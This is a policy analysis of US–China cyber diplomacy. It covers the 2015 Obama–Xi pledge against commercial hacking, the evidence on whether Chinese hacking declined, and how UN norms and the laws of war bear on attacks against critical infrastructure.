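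Refusing to negotiate hasn't protected American utilities either. Vish argues that Washington must state clearly what it will not accept before it can punish anyone convincingly. A pledge could help with that even if China broke it, because allies may be more willing to join sanctions over a promise Xi made himself than over a rule Washington announced alone. But officials might treat the pledge as a substitute for defence and neglect the utilities' security.

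## What did the 2015 Obama–Xi pledge achieve, and why did it erode?

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover attacks on power grids or other infrastructure, but it is the closest the two countries have come to a mutual limit on hacking, so it is the natural precedent for a pledge on infrastructure. China accepted a distinction between commercial theft and other spying that it had rejected a year earlier, and for about two years security companies saw much less Chinese theft of business secrets. But the decline had begun more than a year before the promise, and in 2018 the United States again accused China of stealing on a large scale.

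### The Cyber Working Group and the 2014 indictment

US Secretary of State John Kerry announced a US–China Cyber Working Group during a visit to China in April 2013. It first met in Washington on July 8, with civilian and military officials from both countries. They discussed espionage, intellectual property theft and rules for governments' behaviour in cyberspace, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). They also wanted their national computer emergency teams to work together more closely, and planned to meet again that year.

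The meeting came a few weeks after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began leaking documents about American hacking abroad. Earlier that year, a private security report had accused the Chinese army's Unit 61398 of stealing from companies for years, and Washington had hoped to use the publicity to press Beijing. The leaks took away much of that advantage, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the American company behind the Unit 61398 report.

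On May 19, 2014, the Justice Department announced the indictment of five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts. These were the first criminal charges the United States had brought against known state hackers. The six alleged victims were Westinghouse, SolarWorld's American subsidiaries, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the steelworkers' union.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* shows what kind of spying Washington wanted to stop. In 2010, while Westinghouse was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state company, one officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's designs for the plants' pipes. In 2012, another allegedly helped steal thousands of files from SolarWorld, including information about its cash flow and advice from its lawyers, at about the time the US government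 found that Chinese rivals were selling solar products below fair value. No court has tested these allegations, because the officers never stood trial.

Within hours, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the charges fabricated and said that China's government and military had never stolen trade secrets by hacking (*China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*, 2014). He accused the United States of hacking and wiretapping Chinese ministries, companies and universities, and announced that China was suspending the Working Group, which had existed for 13 months.

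The counter-charge had some substance. Snowden's documents described an elaborate NSA effort to get into the systems of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Washington replied that it had done this for national security and had not passed Huawei's secrets to American firms. The two governments mainly disagreed about whether that difference mattered. American officials treated political and military espionage as normal and theft on behalf of companies as wrong. China's vice foreign minister, Li Baodong, rejected the distinction in June 2014 as a double standard, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*. A year later the two governments held their broad annual dialogue and listed 127 outcomes. Segal (2015) noted in *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?* that these did not include an agreement on cyberspace.

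### The threat of sanctions

China's position changed within three months. In April 2015 Obama had signed an order that let him impose sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. In June the government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps federal employees' files, and officials blamed China. The hackers took about 22 million people's records. This was ordinary espionage by Washington's own standard, and the director of national intelligence told Congress that it did not count as an attack, but it made American officials much less patient.

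On August 30, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had benefited from stolen secrets. Glaser and Vitello (2016), in *Xi's First State Visit to US*, believe that officials timed the leak to force a decision before Xi's state visit in September. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, was in Beijing at about that time and apparently warned that continued theft would spoil the visit.

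Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington from September 9 to 12. His delegation included officials from the ministries of public security, state security and justice and from the internet regulator, according to The Diplomat (2015). After a meeting that ran through Friday night, an American official spoke of "substantial agreement", and the administration set the sanctions aside without ruling them out, Fortune (2015) reported. Obama kept up the pressure on September 16, calling the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". Around the same time, China arrested a handful of hackers whom it linked to the OPM break-in.

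Many people concluded that the threat of sanctions had worked, and the sequence of events does make it the most likely reason that China agreed to a text that September. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, was less sure. He wrote on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that the proposed sanctions were small compared with what American companies had lost, and that China could have retaliated against American firms. He suspected that Washington had either threatened something worse or given something in return, though he had no direct evidence of either. The sequence of events is weaker evidence of whether China meant to keep its word after the visit.

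### What the two presidents promised

In 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information (White House, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The pledge covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

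A theft therefore broke the promise only if a government carried it out or knowingly supported it, and only if the purpose was to help business. The pledge would have allowed the OPM break-in. It would also have allowed an air force to steal a company's fighter jet design in order to build a similar jet or shoot one down. Goldsmith pointed out that the text also did not cover private hackers whom a government knew about but did not support.

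Goldsmith at first thought that China might not have accepted the part about intent, because Xi left it out of his remarks beside Obama, but he withdrew the point two days later in *Correction/Update* (2015). China's version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), contains the same commitment in the same words. In another paragraph of that list, the two countries go further in one way by affirming that companies, as well as states, should not use illegal methods to gain technology and commercial advantages.

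The pledge's clearest achievement was China's written agreement to the distinction that Li had dismissed 15 months earlier. Beijing conceded little in principle, since it had always denied stealing trade secrets and could say the promise restated its existing policy. But American officials could now accuse China of breaking its own commitment, where before they could complain only that it had ignored an American rule. In November the leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, endorsed a similar rule for themselves.

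The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, as far as their own laws allowed, and to set up a ministerial dialogue, a hotline and a group of senior experts on rules for state behaviour.

### The promise on infrastructure that never appeared

Five days before the announcement, the *New York Times* had led readers to expect a very different agreement. In *US and China seek arms deal for cyberspace*, Sanger (2015) reported, citing officials involved, that the two countries were discussing a commitment that neither would be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure with cyberweapons in peacetime. The commitment could have covered power stations, banks, mobile phone networks and hospitals. Sanger did not expect the deal to address the theft of trade secrets.

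The presidents instead banned commercial theft and did not mention infrastructure. They said only that they "welcome" a July 2015 report by UN experts, which included a rule against damaging infrastructure. One of Sanger's sources had warned that the leaders might offer only a "generic embrace" of that report. Just Security's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* doubted that the final wording went even that far, since a government can welcome a report without endorsing its contents. Glaser and Vitello list a promise not to target infrastructure in peacetime among the summit's results, but neither government's text contains that promise.

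It isn't clear who kept the UN rule out. The United States had proposed it, so *Just Security* suggested that the omission might reflect Chinese reluctance. But Sanger wrote that American hackers would also worry about any peacetime rule against "implants", the code they leave in foreign networks to spy or prepare for later attacks. Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, told him to watch for any ban on "preparing the battlefield". The countries may also have run out of time, since Meng's visit left them less than two weeks.

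Goldsmith had predicted the difficulty in *Don't Get Too Excited About A US-China Arms Control Agreement for Cyber* (Goldsmith, 2015). He argued that the two countries could not easily agree on what counted as critical infrastructure, partly because American military messages travel over private networks, and that espionage was hard to tell from pre-positioning. He was surely right that these problems rule out a detailed treaty like the Iran nuclear deal. They are a weaker argument against a short political promise, and the presidents' 2015 pledge depended on intent, which is at least as hard to establish.

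The 2015 pledge is in one important respect a poor precedent for a promise not to attack infrastructure. The two governments reportedly considered such a promise when both wanted a successful summit, but did not make it. The 2015 pledge also required very little of the United States, which said it already did not steal secrets for its companies. A promise not to attack power grids would restrict both countries' militaries.

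It would also be harder to tell whether such a promise was working. Commercial theft was so common in 2013 that security companies' records would show a large drop. Neither country is known to have caused a blackout in the other, so a year without one would not show that the promise had worked. Pre-positioning is frequent enough to count, but a promise that banned only disruption would not cover it. Volt Typhoon's years inside American utilities did not break the 2015 pledge either, unless the hackers also took business secrets to help Chinese companies.

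The 2015 pledge shows that Beijing can accept a specific limit on hacking, in writing and within weeks, when it wants something from Washington and faces a believable penalty. The pledge alone is not evidence that the limit changed what its hackers did.

### Did Chinese hackers steal less?

The best numbers come from FireEye's study of 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or in support of Chinese state interests. It counted 262 compromises from early 2013 to mid-2016, defining a compromise as a successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were on the networks of American organisations and 80 were elsewhere.

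FireEye saw Chinese hacking fall from more than 60 compromises in February 2013 to only a handful in April 2016, according to a news report reposted by CyberCureME, *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. Reuters, in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported a 90 percent drop in two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

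FireEye could count only the break-ins it found through client investigations, the networks it monitored and its own products. Its monthly chart shows active compromises, so one long intrusion presumably appears in several months, and part of the early decline could be companies finding and removing old intruders. Attribution was also uncertain, because FireEye wrote that it never had a "smoking gun" and relied on accumulated clues such as tools, working hours and language settings. But a drop this large is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, and other companies also saw less commercial hacking.

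A larger reason to doubt that the pledge caused the decline in hacking is that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made their promise. FireEye saw activity drop further just before Xi's visit and suggested that someone might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment. Hacking of government agencies also fell, even though the pledge allowed political and military spying, so the decline probably had a broader cause.

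American pressure may have caused the decline. The indictment of the five officers came in May 2014, very close to the turning point, and their names and photographs were soon public worldwide. If the indictment caused the decline, the pledge may have confirmed a decision that Beijing had already made. But if hackers had been ordered from the top to stop stealing, they should have changed their behaviour together, and FireEye found no coordinated shift. One group used the same tools against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another stopped breaking into American organisations but kept using American servers, presumably to attack other countries.

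Xi was meanwhile reorganising the military, partly to centralise its hackers and direct them towards wartime goals. At the end of 2015 he placed them in a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. This was too late to have started the decline in hacking, although units expecting to be merged may already have been distracted. The anti-corruption campaign fits the dates better, since it began soon after Xi took power in late 2012. It was aimed partly at officials who used state resources for their own ends, and some hackers may have done this. The 2014 indictment alleged that Unit 61398 had assigned one of the five officers to do programming work for a Chinese state company, including a secret database about the iron and steel industries. If officers were doing such work for favours or money, Xi had his own reasons to stop it, but there is no direct evidence that the campaign reduced hacking.

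The hackers could also have become harder to detect. Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company, describes a long shift in Chinese state hacking towards stealthy methods like Volt Typhoon's. It attributes the shift partly to the military reorganisation and partly to public exposure, both under way in 2014. FireEye saw one group replace its tools after a report exposed them. But most evidence of widespread stealth comes from later years, and better concealment alone probably can't explain a 90 percent fall.

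Security companies told Reuters that some Chinese hacking groups had turned from American targets to Russian and Ukrainian military targets, Indian political groups and Mongolian mining. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* also carried a report that one group, known as Mirage or APT15, appeared to have ended a run of attacks on the American energy sector. The pledge did not require the group to stop these attacks, which again suggests that hackers were responding to more than the pledge's wording.

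The commercial hacking that continued after the pledge shows how hard it was to check compliance, even with good data. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them entered four firms connected with semiconductors, but FireEye saw no theft there. At an American technology company, one group gathered files about navigation software, apparently to steal them. Such software is useful in both cars and missiles, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not tell whether a theft like this was economic or military espionage without seeing how the thieves used the data.

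Officials also disagreed. In November 2015 the chief of American counterintelligence said he had seen "no indication" of a change, while unnamed officials told the *Washington Post* that the Chinese military had reduced its commercial theft. There is strong evidence that detected Chinese hacking of American companies fell between 2014 and 2016, but only weak evidence that the pledge was the main reason. The pledge may well have helped keep hacking low after September 2015, since a visible return to theft could have revived the sanctions.

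### The evidence of renewed theft

Reports on the pledge were positive until the autumn of 2017. In November, *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) described a meeting in which American participants had warned their Chinese counterparts about "backsliding". Chinese hackers seemed to be targeting technologies with both civilian and military uses, which the pledge might not cover. The Americans asked Beijing to respect the spirit of the agreement as well as its letter, but Segal did not hear an answer.

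The accusations became official in March 2018, when a report by the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government had for over a decade conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to get confidential business information, according to Asia Times. The report followed a seven-month investigation of China's treatment of American technology under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair practices. A November update found that the theft had become more frequent and sophisticated since March, as FreightWaves' *USTR* reported.

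These reports are useful but not neutral, because the administration was using them to justify tariffs on up to $60 billion of Chinese goods. The finding that covers "over a decade" also includes many years before China made the pledge. In his memorandum on the findings, published in the Federal Register (2018), Trump wrote that the intrusions served China's scientific progress, military modernisation and economic development. The pledge would not have covered theft for military modernisation.

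In December, prosecutors followed with a more specific criminal case against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of the hacking group APT10 who worked for a company in Tianjin. The Department of Justice alleged that they acted with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security and that the group's campaigns ran from about 2006 to about 2018. The Washington Times (2018) reported that they allegedly stole from at least 45 American technology companies and government agencies, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The group had also broken into firms that manage computer systems for others, which the FBI's director compared to stealing a maintenance supervisor's keys to hundreds of apartments.

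This is the stronger evidence, because it names people, an employer and a branch of the Chinese state. It still consists of allegations, and some of them describe spying that the pledge permitted. The group allegedly took personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which a foreign intelligence service would be expected to want. But Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, referred to hackers who steal "for the apparent benefit of Chinese industries", and Xi had promised to prevent that kind of theft.

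"Erode" may also be the wrong word, because the group in this case may have kept stealing from 2006 to 2018 without a period of restraint. The defendants in 2014 were army officers, while those in 2018 worked for a company that worked with a civilian ministry. The military may have cut back on commercial hacking while the Ministry of State Security and its contractors continued more quietly. That would explain both the decline and the indictment, but two cases are weak evidence for it.

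China denied the accusations, as it had in 2014. Its foreign ministry called the APT10 charges groundless and the prosecution "a serious violation of the basic norms of international relations", according to Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*.

The promise was easy to erode, partly because its wording on intent let a hacker defend almost any theft of advanced technology as military espionage. It also set no penalty for violations, so enforcement depended on Washington's willingness to impose sanctions. Obama had kept that threat in reserve, and it was most effective while China still had something to lose by angering the White House. Once Trump was preparing tariffs over a long list of complaints, keeping the promise would have gained Beijing little.

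### The meetings that followed

The new High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime first met in Washington on December 1, 2015. The two sides agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should respond, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They planned a joint tabletop exercise for the spring and left the design of the hotline for later. They also discussed the OPM case, which China's state news agency later reported had "turned out to be a criminal case" and not the work of a state. Washington did not confirm or deny this.

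That exchange exposed a weakness in the system of requests. A government that receives a complaint about its own spies can respond by arresting some criminals, and the other side must then accept that explanation or reveal how it knows the explanation is false. Beijing could easily have used its later claim that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang in such a reply.

By the second dialogue, in Beijing in June 2016, officials had held the exercise and agreed on the hotline's scope and procedures. They planned to test the hotline before September. They also decided to exchange samples of malicious software regularly, according to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). The senior experts' group on rules for state behaviour had already met for the first time, and the two sides discussed it.

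The third dialogue met in Washington on December 7, 2016, six weeks before Obama left office. The hotline was now operating, nearly 15 months after the presidents had promised it. Officials were keeping a joint status report on their cases, and both governments renewed the pledge against commercial theft. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), they also intended to give each other timely help with incidents affecting critical infrastructure. This was the closest the dialogue came to a mutual limit, but it only offered assistance and did not prohibit either side from causing an incident. The summary does not mention the experts' group.

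Trump and Xi replaced this series with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, one of four forums they agreed on at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017. It met once, on October 4, and its agenda added deportations, drugs and fugitives to hacking. Both sides reaffirmed the 2015 commitments and kept the hotline, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). On help with infrastructure incidents, they now went no further than "considering future efforts". The five points they carried over from 2015 included the search for common rules but not the experts' group that was supposed to conduct it.

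The ministers wrote that they wanted enough progress "to make possible another Dialogue in 2018", but none took place. China had announced the end of the Working Group in 2014, but this time the two governments stopped meeting without an announcement. The trade dispute is the most likely reason. By March 2018 the Trump administration had moved its complaints about hacking into a tariff case, and it had less use for a forum in which ministers praised each other's cooperation. The meeting's wider agenda had probably already made it less important to people who worked on cybersecurity.

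The pledge's arrangements for handling ordinary crime seem to have worked best. Officials met on schedule for a year, traded information about cases, and held an exercise that both sides described as informative and effective. Guo Shengkun, the Chinese minister who co-chaired every round, spoke of "tangible results", according to *China, US urge maintenance of bilateral dialogue mechanism to combat cybercrime* (2016). The value of this cooperation is hard to judge because none of the joint summaries gives the number of requests each side sent or how many the other answered.

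The hotline is harder to assess. Both sides said they would keep using it, but the summaries describe no incident in which it made a difference. The presidents had set it up only to let senior officials step in when a request for help got stuck. The two sides did not describe it as a line for urgent and significant incidents until 2017, when the talks that were supposed to review its use were about to end. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 could have the same trouble if nobody beyond the two leaders has a stake in it.

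The experts' group accomplished the least, although its subject was the closest to a pledge on infrastructure. The armed forces were also missing from the talks. Military officials had attended the Working Group in 2013, but neither government named its military among the participants in December 2015. When Americans raised military hacking at the unofficial meeting in November 2017, the Chinese side would not discuss it. Segal thought Beijing was still angry about the 2014 indictment of the five officers.

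## What do UN norms and the laws of war already forbid?

In 2015, experts from the US and Chinese governments accepted a UN rule that a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. Obama and Xi left infrastructure out of the pledge they made three months later. The UN rule is voluntary, forbids little that the law didn't already forbid, and probably does not cover pre-positioning. In wartime, the laws of armed conflict allow attacks on some power grids. The United States has never joined the treaty with the strongest protections for water supplies, dams and nuclear power stations.

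### The norms of 2015

UN norms are voluntary, non-binding rules of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. In June 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven of them in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field*. The General Assembly later called on all UN members to be guided by them.

Four of the norms deal directly with infrastructure or its defenders. A state should not damage other countries' infrastructure, and it should protect its own. It should respond when another state asks for help responding to an attack on infrastructure, or asks it to curb malicious activity coming from its territory. It should not harm other countries' emergency response teams (the specialists who help hacking victims recover) or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad.

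The duty to respond is modest. A second group of experts explained the norms in more detail in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). They wrote that a government should offer whatever help is reasonably available but should not be expected to guarantee a result. If Washington asked Beijing to stop hackers working from Chinese territory, Beijing could reply that it had looked and found nothing.

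The norm protecting response teams is stricter than the one protecting infrastructure because it covers any "activity to harm" their systems, whether or not that activity breaks international law. A government that planted disk-wiping software on a team's computers would arguably break this norm even before the software wiped anything. The experts chose narrower wording for power grids, although they could have protected them in the same way.

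### What the infrastructure norm leaves open

Under the infrastructure norm, a state "should not conduct or knowingly support" digital activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use in serving the public.

"Knowingly" applies only to support. A government that attacks a grid itself can't plead ignorance, but one that pays a contractor and never asks about its targets might try. Another norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful hacking, partly closes this gap. The 2021 United Nations experts said a government need not monitor everything on its networks. But it should take reasonable steps once it learns of such activity or another state notifies it in good faith, so a victim can remove the excuse of ignorance by notifying it.

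The words "contrary to its obligations" weaken the norm most. The 2015 United Nations report makes clear that the norms do not prohibit anything international law allows, so an attack on a power grid breaks the norm only if it already breaks some other rule. (The report's own summary omits this condition, which makes the norm look like a flat ban.)

The UN Charter forbids the use of force, and other rules forbid coercive intervention in a country's internal affairs. Opening a dam's gates by remote control and drowning people downstream would surely count as force, but it is less certain that a blackout of a few hours would. A government could also argue that it was acting in self-defence or taking a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act permitted as a proportionate response to another state's unlawful act.

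The law is even less clear on intrusions that disrupt nothing. In 2025 UN members agreed that hacking that falls short of a use of force may violate a country's sovereignty "depending on the circumstances", but did not specify them. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech that state practice did not support a general ban on cyber operations in another country's territory without its consent. On that view, neither Volt Typhoon nor American hackers who entered a Chinese utility would necessarily be breaking international law.

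It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies to the whole phrase or only to "damages". If it applies to the whole phrase, a spy who accidentally crashes a control network by scanning it has not broken the norm. If it applies only to "damages", any unlawful activity that impairs the service could break the norm, even by accident. The difference would matter a great deal if an autonomous agent sent to map a grid tripped a breaker without being instructed to, because the government that launched it could truthfully say that it had intended only to map the grid.

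The most natural reading does not forbid pre-positioning, because an intruder who waits has not damaged or impaired anything. The hackers spent ten months in the Littleton utility's network without causing a known outage. Counting hidden software as damage would also outlaw most espionage, which neither country has offered to give up.

The 2021 experts came closest to addressing pre-positioning in their advice on a different norm, which covers the supply chain. They suggested that governments could prohibit putting harmful hidden functions in products used in critical infrastructure, or exploiting software flaws in those products. But they presented this as a domestic measure that states "can consider", so it is a weak basis for accusing a foreign intelligence service of breaking a commitment.

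The last phrase, about services to the public, plainly covers power and water companies. It probably leaves out the systems that control nuclear weapons, because a military network doesn't provide such services, at least not directly.

### What UN members added in 2021 and 2025

In the 2021 United Nations report, experts from 25 countries, again including the United States and China, confirmed that each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. Their examples include energy, water, health care, finance, telecommunications and elections. They also encouraged governments to review their own operations that "may impact" another state's infrastructure. This is more useful for limiting pre-positioning than the norm itself, since a lawyer or minister can review a plan to enter a foreign utility before anyone has damaged it. But the review would be internal, so the other country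 couldn't know whether it had taken place.

A working group open to all UN members then met for five years and finished in July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group on security of and in* (2025) warns that industrial control systems, firewalls, routers and VPNs are increasingly vulnerable. Volt Typhoon had been exploiting several of these for years. The group did not adopt a new norm on infrastructure. In the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position on the adoption of the* (2025), El Salvador complained that the final version no longer named the health, maritime, aviation, financial, energy and water sectors, although members had agreed a year earlier to list them.

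Members agreed that language models had made malicious hacking easier, including through AI-generated malware, and that AI systems and their training data needed protection. They set no limit on using AI in an attack and did not address how closely a human should supervise one. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize AI threats, according to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, but the United States and Israel opposed going into depth because they thought the subject lay outside the group's mandate. They objected to the forum, so their position need not stop Washington from discussing AI attacks with Beijing directly.

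The most practical result was a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. UN officials test it every six months by messaging each country's contacts, and governments practised using it in a simulation in March 2025.

### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The working group's successor is a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. At its first meeting, in March 2026, members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair, but Russia objected to how UN officials had handled her nomination, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. At the first full session, on July 20–24, members adopted agendas for the 2026 and 2027 sessions and argued about how to appoint the heads of the two smaller groups meant to do the detailed work, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT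 Security*. Governments also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that had applied to take part.

Access Now's *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT security* noted that AI was a major topic in July. But the session produced no new rule on AI or infrastructure. López also co-chairs a separate UN dialogue on AI governance. The two smaller groups are scheduled to first meet on December 7–11, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. One will discuss specific threats, which could include attacks on infrastructure.

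A stricter norm is unlikely soon. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, and members still disagree about whether to apply the existing norms or negotiate binding ones. In a 2025 statement, China and ten other countries regretted the lack of progress towards binding obligations.

### What the laws of war allow

The laws of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, apply only once an armed conflict exists. The 2015 experts listed some principles of international humanitarian law without naming it. The 2021 experts named it but called for more study of how and when its principles apply to hacking. Whether a cyberattack alone could start an armed conflict is unsettled. China also has reservations about applying these laws to cyberspace at all.

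The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. An attacker may strike only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. A substation that feeds a naval base can qualify even if it also supplies homes. American doctrine also counts some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, which could expose more of a country's energy industry to attack.

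Even then, the rule of proportionality forbids the attacker from causing civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it expects. The harm from attacking a power grid can spread far beyond the target. When American-led bombing destroyed much of Iraq's electricity supply in 1991, water pumping and sewage treatment failed too.

An attacker must also choose the feasible method that spares civilians most. This rule could favour hacking, because switching off a substation for six hours may hurt fewer people than bombing it. A pledge against such cyberattacks that stayed in force during a war might therefore push commanders towards more destructive weapons, which is a good reason to limit it to peacetime.

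These rules may not cover some cyberattacks. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", and lawyers disagree about whether disabling a system without breaking it is violent. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks it is. The Tallinn Manual, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts counted a loss of function only if the owner had to replace physical parts. On the narrower view, freezing a city's payments for a week might not be an attack.

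The Protocol gives a few kinds of infrastructure extra protection:

- **Water supplies.** A party to the Protocol may not attack drinking water installations or "render useless" the systems civilians depend on in order to deny them water. The protection is narrower where those systems directly support military action, but even then an attack must not leave civilians so short of water that they starve or have to move.
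- **Dams and nuclear power stations.** These are off limits even when they are military objectives, if an attack might release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The protection ends only in narrow cases, such as a nuclear station that gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, when an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support.

Ordinary power stations and banks get no such special protection. The rule on nuclear stations also depends on what the attack might release, so an intruder who safely disconnected a station from the grid might not violate the rule.

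### Which treaties the two countries have joined

Both countries are parties to the UN Charter and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. China joined Additional Protocol I in 1983. The United States signed it in 1977, but Ronald Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that he would not seek ratification, and the United States has still not ratified it.

The United States accepts many of the Protocol's rules, including proportionality, as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. It does not accept the special rule on dams and nuclear power stations, and the Pentagon's law of war manual treats them as lawful targets if an attack satisfies the ordinary rules. China is a member, but the Protocol binds it towards a non-member like the United States only if the non-member accepts and applies the Protocol. In a war between the two countries, neither could rely on the treaty alone to protect its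 dams from the other.

### Would a pledge only repeat the UN norm?

A pledge that copied the UN wording would add little. Experts from both governments accepted the norm in 2015 and again in 2021, and a third endorsement would leave the same gaps. The pledge could also do some harm if other countries concluded that the norm had no force until two governments repeated it to each other.

The norm's record does not suggest that restating it would help. A Russian diplomat was among the experts who approved it on June 26, 2015. Six months later, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian state hackers cut power in Ukraine. They had apparently already been inside the power companies' networks when the experts approved the norm. The case shows that a government can approve such a text while preparing to do what it seems to forbid, though one case can't show that the norm never restrains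 anyone.

The case for a separate pledge is that two governments can be more specific than a body of all UN members. They could name the systems the pledge covers, whereas the 2025 text dropped even the general list of sectors. The 2015 United Nations report already encourages states to tell each other which kinds of infrastructure they consider critical, so Washington and Beijing could present an exchange of lists as following the UN's advice.

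More contacts would be a smaller gain, because the UN directory already exists and the two leaders agreed in September on their own channel for AI incidents. Neither arrangement is publicly known to set a deadline for replying, and a promise to answer within an hour would help more during a blackout than another telephone number.

Penalties for violations would be a newer step, since the UN reports set none for breaking a norm. The consensus rule would also let either country block a finding against itself. The two governments could agree to suspend some other benefit, such as part of their trade deal, after a serious violation. They did nothing like this in 2015, though, and even with a penalty agreed in advance, one side would still have to prove who was responsible.

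The best argument for a pledge is that it could correct the norm's wording. The norm forbids disruption only if it also violates international law. The two governments could drop that condition and promise not to disrupt named civilian systems in peacetime. Neither could then answer a complaint about a blackout by disputing what counts as force. They could also forbid keeping access to those systems, which the UN norm does not clearly do, but both would then have to give up operations that their lawyers can now defend.

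## What limits does Beijing say it would accept?

Beijing says states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or turn cyberspace into a battlefield, and it has proposed international rules since 2011. But its texts are much clearer about a government's rights over its own networks than about limits on its hacking abroad. Chinese scholars made more specific proposals in 2026, though they don't speak for the state.

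### Cyber sovereignty

Under an official Chinese definition of cyber sovereignty, states have jurisdiction over the networks and online activity in their territory and may make internet policy to suit their national conditions. The definition also bars any country from using the internet to undermine another's interests (quoted in McKune, 2015, *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*).

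The principle covers online content as well as equipment. Meyer wrote in *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* (2015) that Western governments tend to think of cybersecurity as keeping the internet open and secure, while China and Russia also want to control its content. Beijing could therefore object to a foreign website that supports separatists on the same grounds as a cyberattack that caused a blackout. Levite and Lyu explained in *Chinese-American Relations in Cyberspace* (2019) that American officials see the principle as a claimed right to censor and to shut US companies out of the Chinese market. In September 2019, China gave a UN working group a detailed paper defending states' right to keep strict controls on the internet, and 27 countries responded by calling for a "free, open" cyberspace, McCarthy reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Washington could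 hardly sign a pledge that treated political speech as an attack, so any agreement would have to be limited to attacks that disrupt equipment.

China's principle of sovereignty in cyberspace may go further than the UN norm in restricting hacking. The Chinese government's December 2021 paper *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* defines this sovereignty as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence". The paper also lists "unauthorized penetration" of another state's networks among the acts that may break international law, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*. Taken literally, this would cover the Littleton break-in, which the Pentagon's reading of the law would not necessarily forbid.

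The sentence is ambiguous, however. It also mentions disruption and damage, so a Chinese lawyer could argue that penetration counts only if it causes them. Read literally, the sentence would also rule out China's own spying, so Beijing probably finds the principle more useful for complaining about American hackers than for restraining its own. American negotiators could still quote it back to Beijing. Since Beijing denies sending Volt Typhoon, it could agree that such intrusions are wrong without admitting to any.

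### The draft codes of 2011 and 2015

China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code in September 2011. Under the *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011), states that chose to join would promise not to use networks for "hostile activities or acts of aggression" and not to spread "information weapons". Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, thought the sponsors were clever to propose a voluntary code, because American administrations had become reluctant to sign anything that needed Senate consent.

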